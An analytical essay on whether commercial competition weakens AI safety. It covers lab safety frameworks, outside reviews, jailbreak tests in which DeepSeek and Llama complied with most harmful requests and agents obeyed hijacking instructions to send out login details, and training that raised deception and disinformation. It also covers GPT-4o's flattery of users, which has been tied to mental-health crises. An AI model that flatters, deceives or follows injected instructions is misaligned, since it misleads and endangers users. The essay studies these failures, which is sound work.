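The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had also in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. Its reviewers said one common feature was that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". But Google DeepMind also expanded its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta added detail on how it identifies threats.

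The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, and averaged the areas to get an overall score. These are the results for the five companies that have published safety frameworks:

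| | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B+ |
| **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B− |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B− |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | D+ |
| **xAI** | F (0.65) | D− | D | D |

The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Small differences between grades mean little, because reviewers chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and another panel could easily have reversed a close result. OpenAI, for example, fell from the C+ it got in the previous edition, but missed keeping it by 0.02.

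A more serious limitation is that companies control most of the evidence. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that tests carefully and publishes little will get a worse grade than its work deserves. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

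The grades cannot show that competition caused the failures. The leading developers compete most intensely but have the best grades, whereas we might expect them to score badly if competition alone determined safety. Their better grades would fit Jagadeesan and colleagues' argument that newcomers have less reputation to lose, but could also reflect the leaders' larger budgets for safety work and larger staffs to document it.

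The finding on weakened promises is more useful than the grades, because anyone can compare two versions of a policy. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, makes a stronger claim in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies are not that permissive. OpenAI's clause still rules out a meaningful increase in overall risk, and Anthropic still promises to weigh the risks of its models against their benefits, although each company makes that judgement about its own products.

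### How far outsiders can check

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

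But Anthropic requires such a review only in certain circumstances. In February 2026 it said that its models did not yet require one, although it was already running pilots. Williams and Freund conclude that in the meantime the company will in effect be assessing its own work. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that outside testers are less independent where the developer offers to pay them, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI do. This also affects competition, because Anthropic promises to match its rivals' safety only if it has strong evidence of what they do, and companies that mostly check themselves give each other little such evidence.

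### Delays, pauses and shared tests

Companies have also held back products they could have sold. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks without human guidance. Some of these runs cost under $50, according to the Future of Life Institute. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. The restriction probably cost Anthropic less than a complete delay would have, because a company can still sell restricted access to selected customers.

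OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the best evidence that a developer can follow its safety framework under competition. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, a model not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pause development at that point until it had better safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

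OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI reported that tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." New monitoring increased the computing power needed for the activity it covered by about 20%. In the race models, a developer would try to avoid this kind of spending.

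The large run resumed on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company judged the safeguards sufficient for release and had used some of the delay to improve the model. When tested with attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a simulated test based on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

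There are reasons not to read too much into the pause. It lasted only two weeks, smaller-scale training continued, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI may also have been protecting its reputation after an embarrassing break-in, although it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time because its models were reaching the highest thresholds. Still, OpenAI at least acted on its old commitment before replacing it, whereas Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the levels that would have been hardest to meet.

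OpenAI later described stopping its training and evaluations as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes. By mid-2026 all three companies had expressed support for the option of a coordinated pause, but the Future of Life Institute found that none had committed to going first. OpenAI's two-week stop shows that a company can pause briefly while its rivals continue, but not what it would do if the safeguards took a year.

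Developers have done some safety work together. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each published the results. This helps with free-riding on fault-finding, because each company tests the other's models and has its own tested in return. But the models were already on the market, so the exercise could not have stopped an unsafe release. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is a more permanent arrangement. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much they share, since much of the information would help attackers if it became public.

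### Other reasons for the cuts

Competition is not the only explanation for the changes, and for some of them it may not be the main one.

| Change | What connects it to competition | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shorter testing at OpenAI** | Press reports based on unnamed sources | Automated tests and smaller updates |
| **Late or missing system cards** | Timing | Disagreement about which releases need one |
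| **OpenAI's clause about rivals** | The wording of the clause | A belief that safeguards achieve less when a rival has none |
| **Anthropic's dropped promise to pause** | The policy and an executive's statements | Ambiguous tests, weak regulation and standards that nobody could meet |
| **Weaker promises at Google DeepMind and Meta** | Reviewers' reading of the frameworks | Rewrites to meet new laws |

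A developer may drop a test because it is no longer informative. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, a model that failed quick tests of biological knowledge was probably not dangerous. In announcing its rewrite of the policy, Anthropic explained that its newer models pass most of these tests. The results can no longer show that the risk is low, but they do not prove that it is high. A company with no competitors would have had the same problem, but it might have waited for the slower laboratory studies.

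Less frequent testing can be more thorough. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum time between its full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations when they could have been improving their methods. The company had also missed its previous deadline by three days. Its explanation is believable, though the change also suited a company trying to move quickly.

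Staff changes are harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If experienced people leave or move to other work, testing can suffer without anyone deciding to cut it. But some safety staff may leave because they think the company is moving too fast, in which case their departures would be a result of competition as well as a cause of weaker testing.

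Political changes have led developers to publish more about their safety work but promise less about when they would stop. Anthropic blamed its rewrite partly on the US government's shift toward putting competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. But California, New York and the EU began to require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to the approaching deadlines.

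Anthropic's most persuasive reason apart from competition is that some of its old requirements may have been impossible to meet alone. It cites a RAND report that concluded that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A monopolist would face the same limit but could keep its promise and wait until such security existed, whereas Anthropic expected its rivals to carry on without that security.

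## Whether users can recognise safety and will pay for it

Developers would have less need for promises of restraint if customers reliably left careless companies. In the example with two developers, thorough testing became the better choice once customers shifted more than 1 in profit towards the careful firm. Customers will leave a careless company only if they can tell which product is safer, the harm falls on them, and they can switch without losing much.

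### When buyers cannot tell

*The Market for “Lemons”* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of buyers who cannot judge quality. It uses the example of used cars. Suppose a car's quality is anywhere between 0 and 2, its owner values it at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. Every car should then be sold. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of cars worth more than that stop selling too, and the average car on offer is worth only 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

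AI developers can choose how safe to make their products, which turns Akerlof's problem into one of free-riding. In an invented example with five developers, a safe chatbot is worth $20 a month to a user and costs $16 to provide, while a careless one is worth $10 and costs $8. Users know how many of the five developers are careless but not which ones, so they pay what an average chatbot is worth.

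| Careless developers | Price | Profit per user, careful developer | Profit per user, careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $20 | $4 | – |
| **One** | $18 | $2 | $10 |
| **Two** | $16 | $0 | $8 |
| **All five** | $10 | – | $2 |

The first developer to drop its safety work raises its profit from $4 to $10 and costs the other four $2 each. The second goes from $2 to $8. Once all five are careless, they earn $2 each, down from $4 when all were careful. If users could tell the chatbots apart, a careless developer would get only $10 for its product and would earn $2, while a careful one would earn $4, so none would have a reason to cut corners.

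The chatbot market is less anonymous than the used-car market because it has a few famous brands, and people can form a separate opinion of each. But people learn little about rare dangers from ordinary use, and Askell and colleagues warn that waiting for failures to appear exposes customers and the public to harm that may be irreversible.

People find it hard to judge even the quality that affects them directly. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was correct, yet those with no other information hardly improved their estimates of how many systems were bad. They used AI too little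 when few systems were bad and too much when many were.

Erlei and colleagues gave other participants an accuracy score for each system, although a third of the bad systems also scored well. With the scores, participants got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten when 30% of the systems were bad, and 0.8 more when 60% were. When 90% were bad, the scores made no clear difference. The scores led people to choose better systems, but not to use AI more often. This suggests that even an imperfect safety label could move customers from one seller to another. But the experiment varied accuracy, which directly affected participants' own pay. It also replaced the ten systems after every decision, so no system could build a reputation.

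*AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain by the security company F-Secure, found that 42% of users sometimes felt uncertain because they couldn't tell whether an answer was accurate. Nearly half did not question an answer once it sounded right. Users who cannot judge a chatbot's answers are unlikely to be able to judge its safeguards, which they may never trigger.

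### When the harm falls on someone else

Better information does not help if the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Suppose a filter costs $1 a month per user and prevents $5 of harm to strangers, but users would pay only 30 cents for it out of conscience. A developer that added the filter would lose 70 cents a month per user, however clearly it advertised the benefit.

Some buyers may want to use a system harmfully. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which a customer could use to violate people's privacy or suppress political speech. Microsoft argued in 2018 for regulation requiring companies to invest in safeguards against such misuse. Without regulation or liability, a company might not earn back the cost of these safeguards, even if it would prefer to build a system that nobody could misuse.

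F-Secure's survey also asked people who do not use chatbots which security features would matter most to them. The top answers were detecting AI-generated scams (46%), keeping data from being stored or shared (45%) and blocking harmful or manipulative content (43%). These features mainly protect the person using the chatbot. But 51% of non-users said they would not use a chatbot even with a strong security guarantee. F-Secure sells security products, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

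### What people would pay for privacy

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what users value. Zou works at Profound, a company that sells AI-visibility services to brands. She surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the ages and education of AI users nationally. A user's main assistant is the one they use for most of the kinds of task they give AI.

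| | Have heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 99% | 86% | 58% |
| **Gemini** | 96% | 77% | 25% |
| **Claude** | 79% | 34% | 7% |
| **Copilot** | 79% | 35% | 4% |
| **Grok** | 69% | 20% | 2% |
| **DeepSeek** | 45% | 10% | 0.6% |

Trust does not follow this order. Among people who ranked both assistants in each comparison, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 66% put it above Gemini. If trust decided which assistant people used, we might expect Claude to have a much larger share.

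One possible reason is that people who do not use Claude do not share this opinion. Only 41% of those who had heard of Claude but did not use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT the figures were 54% and about 78%. Zou says the smaller platforms earn trust through use, but acknowledges that people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. Trust is also different from knowledge of safety, because using an assistant every day shows whether it is helpful and polite, but not whether it would help someone else commit a crime.

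Zou also ran a choice experiment. Each person made six choices between two hypothetical subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed at random in price and in three other features: whether people at the company might review conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou's model gives each subscription a score,

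*V* = *β*₁ × human review + *β*₂ × training + *β*₃ × sponsored content + *β*₄ × price,

where each of the first three features is 1 if the subscription has it and 0 if not. A higher score makes a subscription more likely to be chosen. Dividing *β*₁ by *β*₄ gives the price difference that would just cancel out the effect of human review.

The model predicts that users would split evenly between two otherwise identical subscriptions if one cost $11.20 more a month but promised that nobody would read their conversations. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and avoiding training on conversations only $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

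These amounts are large next to the $20 or so that a chatbot subscription typically costs, but people were not spending their own money. Only 18% of the users in the survey had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Conditions in the experiment were also ideal for customers to reward a careful company. Participants were told exactly what each subscription did with their data, any breach of privacy would affect them personally, and choosing the other subscription took no effort. In the actual market, about 60% of users did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

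Lack of knowledge seems to limit users' efforts to protect their privacy more than lack of concern does. More than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations. Knowing the company's training policy was associated with using 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats or deleting history, while an extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Zou concludes that the problem is a lack of information. That is plausible, though people who look for privacy settings probably also learn the policy in the process.

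This evidence does not measure whether users would pay to protect third parties, which can conflict with what users want for themselves. Developers can investigate misuse by having people review conversations, as Anthropic's investigators did when they caught hackers using Claude. Of the three features, users would pay the most to avoid human review, but it is also the most likely to protect other people. Selling complete privacy could please a company's customers but make the company less able to stop dangerous users.

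### Has anyone put a price on safety itself?

*Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 1,989 Americans, covering AI for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Purpose affected demand most, and people preferred practical uses most and romance least. Making a product free raised interest sharply, though less for companionship. Privacy and personalisation also affected demand, but the mode of interaction did not.

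Ash and colleagues also found that people thought others were more interested in AI companions than they said they were themselves, and that this gap was largest for the least respectable uses. The researchers interpret the gap as a result of stigma, which makes people understate what they want. The same pressure could distort a survey about safety. Few people would tell a researcher that they prefer the chatbot with fewer safeguards, and many might overstate what they would pay to protect strangers.

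Other experiments also leave safety out. Benedetti and Blasco (2026) registered *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, a study of 2,310 students in six European countries that varies price, accuracy, privacy, usage limits, the tasks covered and image generation. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, a registered study of American adults, includes choices with and without a public-sector provider. No published choice experiment appears to vary how well a chatbot protects other people, so nobody has a good estimate of what consumers would pay for that protection.

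Such an experiment would be easy to design. It could offer people two equally capable assistants, one of which had passed an independent test of whether it refuses to help with violent crime, and vary the price difference. Getting honest answers would be harder, so a version with real subscriptions would be more convincing. The experiment would also need to show people the refusals that come with a safeguard, since users may like the idea of a cautious model but prefer a permissive or flattering one in practice.

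### How firmly users stick to one chatbot

A user who discovers that a chatbot is unsafe may still stay if switching isn't worthwhile. Assistants accumulate past conversations, saved preferences and uploaded files, which a user may lose by moving. Someone who values a safer rival at $3 more a month but would lose $36 worth of saved work and habits by switching would need a year to break even.

Two measurements of how many people use several chatbots seem to conflict. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly briefing from the analytics company Apptopia, found that 86% of American users regularly used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, while 11% used two and 3% used three or more. Zou found that 43% of users sent different kinds of tasks to different assistants.

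Apptopia and Zou counted different things. Apptopia counted mobile apps that a person opened at least five times in a month. Zou asked people to name their main assistant for each of up to six kinds of task, and counted anyone who named two or more assistants. Someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone every day, uses Copilot on an office computer and runs Claude in a browser for programming would have one app in Apptopia's count but would be among Zou's 43%. The same would be true of someone who used a second app only three times a month. Zou's figure also relies on people's own reports, and her respondents came from an online survey panel, whose members may use computers more than most people do.

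Both findings can therefore be right. Most people open one chatbot app out of habit, but many also have another that they already know how to use, so moving one kind of task to it would be easy. They seem to do so where they can see a difference in quality. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of those who used AI for coding, but for only 7% of users overall. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but users have no comparable way to check whether a model's safeguards work.

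Trying a rival chatbot often does little to reduce use of the original one. Apptopia compared the 30 days before and after people downloaded a second chatbot. ChatGPT users who installed Claude then spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. But Claude users who installed ChatGPT, and Grok users who installed either ChatGPT or Claude, spent more time in their original app. These figures measure time per active day, so they don't capture people opening the original app on fewer days. People may also download a second chatbot when they are starting to use AI more generally.

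Market shares have moved quickly despite users' habits. An earlier briefing, Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), put Claude's share of daily active users in the United States at 1.5% in January 2026 and 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45% to 38%. Some of this shift may come from new users, who have no saved conversations to lose. The difficulty of switching therefore seems a smaller obstacle to consumers choosing safer chatbots than the fact that they can't tell which are safer and have no stake in harm to others. Business customers face different difficulties in switching, and often have more reason to check safeguards before they buy.

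### DeepSeek as a test

The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers a natural test of whether weak safeguards drive users away. It released its R1 model in January 2025. Lee (2025) reported in *MMM*, a post for the analytics firm Sensor Tower, that worldwide downloads of DeepSeek's chatbot app in the first 19 days outpaced ChatGPT's. Lee attributed the excitement to reports that DeepSeek had matched or beaten American chatbots at a fraction of the development cost.

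Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported weaknesses in DeepSeek's R1 almost at once. They used automated jailbreaks to put 50 harmful requests to the model, covering cybercrime, misinformation and other illegal activities, and it blocked none of them. Fortune covered the results on 2 February in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025). But Futurism noted that the same attacks also worked 96% of the time on Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta.

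The US government later found similar problems. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task, such as instructions to send out a user's login details.

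The announcement was openly political. The US commerce secretary used it to declare that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", and CAISI compared DeepSeek only with American models. Still, the jailbreak results agree with the earlier test by Cisco and the university. DeepSeek's models spread despite these results, and CAISI found that downloads from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Those downloads come largely from developers and researchers, who can add their own safeguards, so the increase does not show that consumers accepted the risk.

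DeepSeek did not keep its early success among American consumers. Blacker (2026), writing for Apptopia, reported that its app had about 1% of daily users in March 2026. It had 114,000 daily users, 36% fewer than in September, although the market had grown by 22%. Worldwide, DeepSeek had less than 5% of the market, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by The American Bazaar. In Zou's survey, about one in 16 people who had used DeepSeek in the past month made it their main assistant, compared with about two in three for ChatGPT.

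It would be a mistake to read this decline as punishment for weak safeguards, because other explanations fit at least as well.

DeepSeek's capability relative to its rivals could explain both its rise and its decline. Cisco's researchers thought that R1, when it came out, rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that by April 2026 DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the frontier. Consumers who had chosen DeepSeek because it matched the best chatbots then had less reason to keep using it.

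**Price** explains the decline less well. In the 2025 evaluation, an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best. In 2026, DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven tests, yet its share of American app users was tiny. Price probably matters more to developers, who pay by the amount of text a model processes, than to app users, who can use the leading chatbots for free.

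**Distrust of DeepSeek's origin** is the hardest explanation to separate from safety. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. An American who avoided the app because of censorship, or because they feared where their data would go, was responding to a risk to themselves rather than the danger that someone else would misuse it. Meta had the advantage of being American and well known. Its assistant had twice as many users as DeepSeek in Zou's survey, although Llama had done almost as badly as DeepSeek in the 2025 jailbreak test. But Meta can also promote its assistant through its social networks, and by 2026 it had newer models.

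Consumers also had little recent information to act on. CAISI's evaluation of the 2026 model covers capability and cost but gives no results on jailbreaks or hijacking. The case does show that publicly reported weaknesses did not stop a capable new chatbot from attracting users very quickly. Testing whether users leave over safety would require a chatbot whose safeguards visibly failed while its price, ability and ownership stayed much the same.

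## When less safe behaviour attracts users

Some unsafe behaviour makes a product more appealing. Flattery is pleasant, a devoted AI companion is hard to stop using, and an image generator with few limits may attract people who want to misuse it. A careful developer then loses users as well as paying for safety work. In the example with two developers, the careless firm took customers by releasing sooner, but here it could take them even if both firms released on the same day.

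### How tuning for popularity can select for harm

Developers try many versions of a model and keep the ones that do best on some measure, such as users' ratings, sales or retention (the share of users who come back). If a harmful behaviour improves that measure, developers will tend to keep the versions that have it, even if nobody at the company wanted or noticed it.

Suppose a chatbot keeps 95% of its users each month. A more flattering version keeps 96%, but seriously harms one user in 10,000 by encouraging delusions. After a year, the honest version has kept 54% of its original users and the flattering one 61%. A trial with 10,000 people on each version would very probably detect the difference in monthly retention. Only about one person in it would be seriously harmed, and if that person talked to the chatbot for hours every day, they would count as a success. With 500 million users,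 the same rate of harm would affect 50,000 people. A rival that kept its chatbot honest would lose users faster and would be under pressure to copy the flattery.

El and Zou (2025) tested this kind of selection in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, then chose the version they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

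GPT-4o then checked texts on 1,024 new subjects in each field for deception and other harms. El and Zou compared 100 of its classifications with their own and mostly agreed, although it missed some texts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. The table gives results for the second training method. The win rate is the trained model's score against the same model before this training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

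| | Win rate after training | Harm measured | Share of texts before | Share of texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
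| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking result, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, is in the fifth row. The abstract also pairs gains with harms for sales and elections, but in those pairs the gain comes from one model or training method and the harm from another.

Deception rose in five of the six rows, but it was too rare to explain most of the success. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by about three in a thousand. Even if these extra pitches had won all their votes, they would have added less than 0.2 points to a win rate that rose by 6 points. For Qwen's social media posts, extra disinformation could explain at most 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain. So the models mostly won by doing something that the checks did not count as false, and a developer that screened out the false texts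 could probably have kept most of the gain.

The simulated audience is another reason for caution, because it could not look anything up, whereas a real customer who catches a false claim may return the product. When El and Zou asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training, people preferred the later ones in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This shows that the later pitches also appeal more to real people, but not that people would forgive the false claims. The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar traits, misleading sales pitches still became more common after training, but election disinformation on average did not.

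### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

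OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the launch. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves felt that this one was "slightly off". None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The company launched the model because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

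*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees who said that users in the trial were also more likely to come back to this version every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

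Many vocal users hated the update once it was public, and OpenAI dropped it within days, which is some evidence that market pressure can correct such behaviour. But OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The complaints removed the obvious flattery, but a milder form remained for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT causes such crises, since some of those people might have become ill anyway.

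### The protests over GPT-4o's removal

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested both models in 20-turn conversations with another AI model playing a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions. GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back.

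Some users wanted GPT-4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,332 posts with complaints on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the week after the launch, and at least 30.5% of them involved emotional engagement. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

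The protesters were probably a small minority. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model for good that February, it said just 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold. Yet 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people, and their complaints changed the product for everyone. OpenAI said the feedback had directly shaped the personality of its next two models and led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

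Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. This is good evidence that a company can see its safer model as a commercial problem, but it does not show that OpenAI weakened any safeguard to meet the growth goal.

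ChatGPT's share of daily users among seven chatbot apps in the United States fell after the change, from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, according to Apptopia. But Gemini's share roughly doubled to 25% over the same period, helped by its place in Android and Google Search. The number of Americans using ChatGPT also fell in each of the last four months, after OpenAI had begun offering friendlier personalities. ChatGPT's colder manner may have driven some users away, but it can't be the main reason for a decline that continued after the chatbot became warmer.

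### Do people choose flattery when they have a choice?

Experiments can isolate the effect of sycophancy from the other changes that occur when a company replaces a model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some got a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and others got one that did not. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use the model again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

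In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled AI systems (one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging) and chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week trial, people assigned to the sycophantic system became slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

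Other studies suggest the advantage has limits. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings improved as the answers became more supportive, then fell once they became sycophantic. When the conflict concerned a personal relationship, however, warmth ratings rose again for the most flattering answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that people found an objective AI less respectful than the alternatives but talked to it for just as long, with 3.6 exchanges per discussion against 3.3 for the most sycophantic version.

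These findings fit the GPT-4o episode well. Users reject obvious flattery, but many like a milder form, especially when they want personal advice. So competition will probably stop developers from selling the most sycophantic models but not lead them to sell fully honest ones. It is uncertain how strongly sycophancy attracts users, because the experiments measured ratings, intentions and short conversations. The evidence that people return more often comes from OpenAI's own trial, which outsiders know about only through employees.

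### Companion chatbots and Character.AI

Companies that make companion chatbots have the strongest reason to encourage attachment, because they sell it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who used such chatbots. Those who used them more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them at the follow-up. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This pattern could partly reflect people turning to chatbots because their social lives are getting worse.

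OpenAI once gave up business from Replika, an app for making AI friends that ran on its technology. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some OpenAI employees worried about users who depended on their companions to manage depression. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Replika continued without OpenAI, so the decision did more to keep OpenAI uninvolved than to protect Replika's users.

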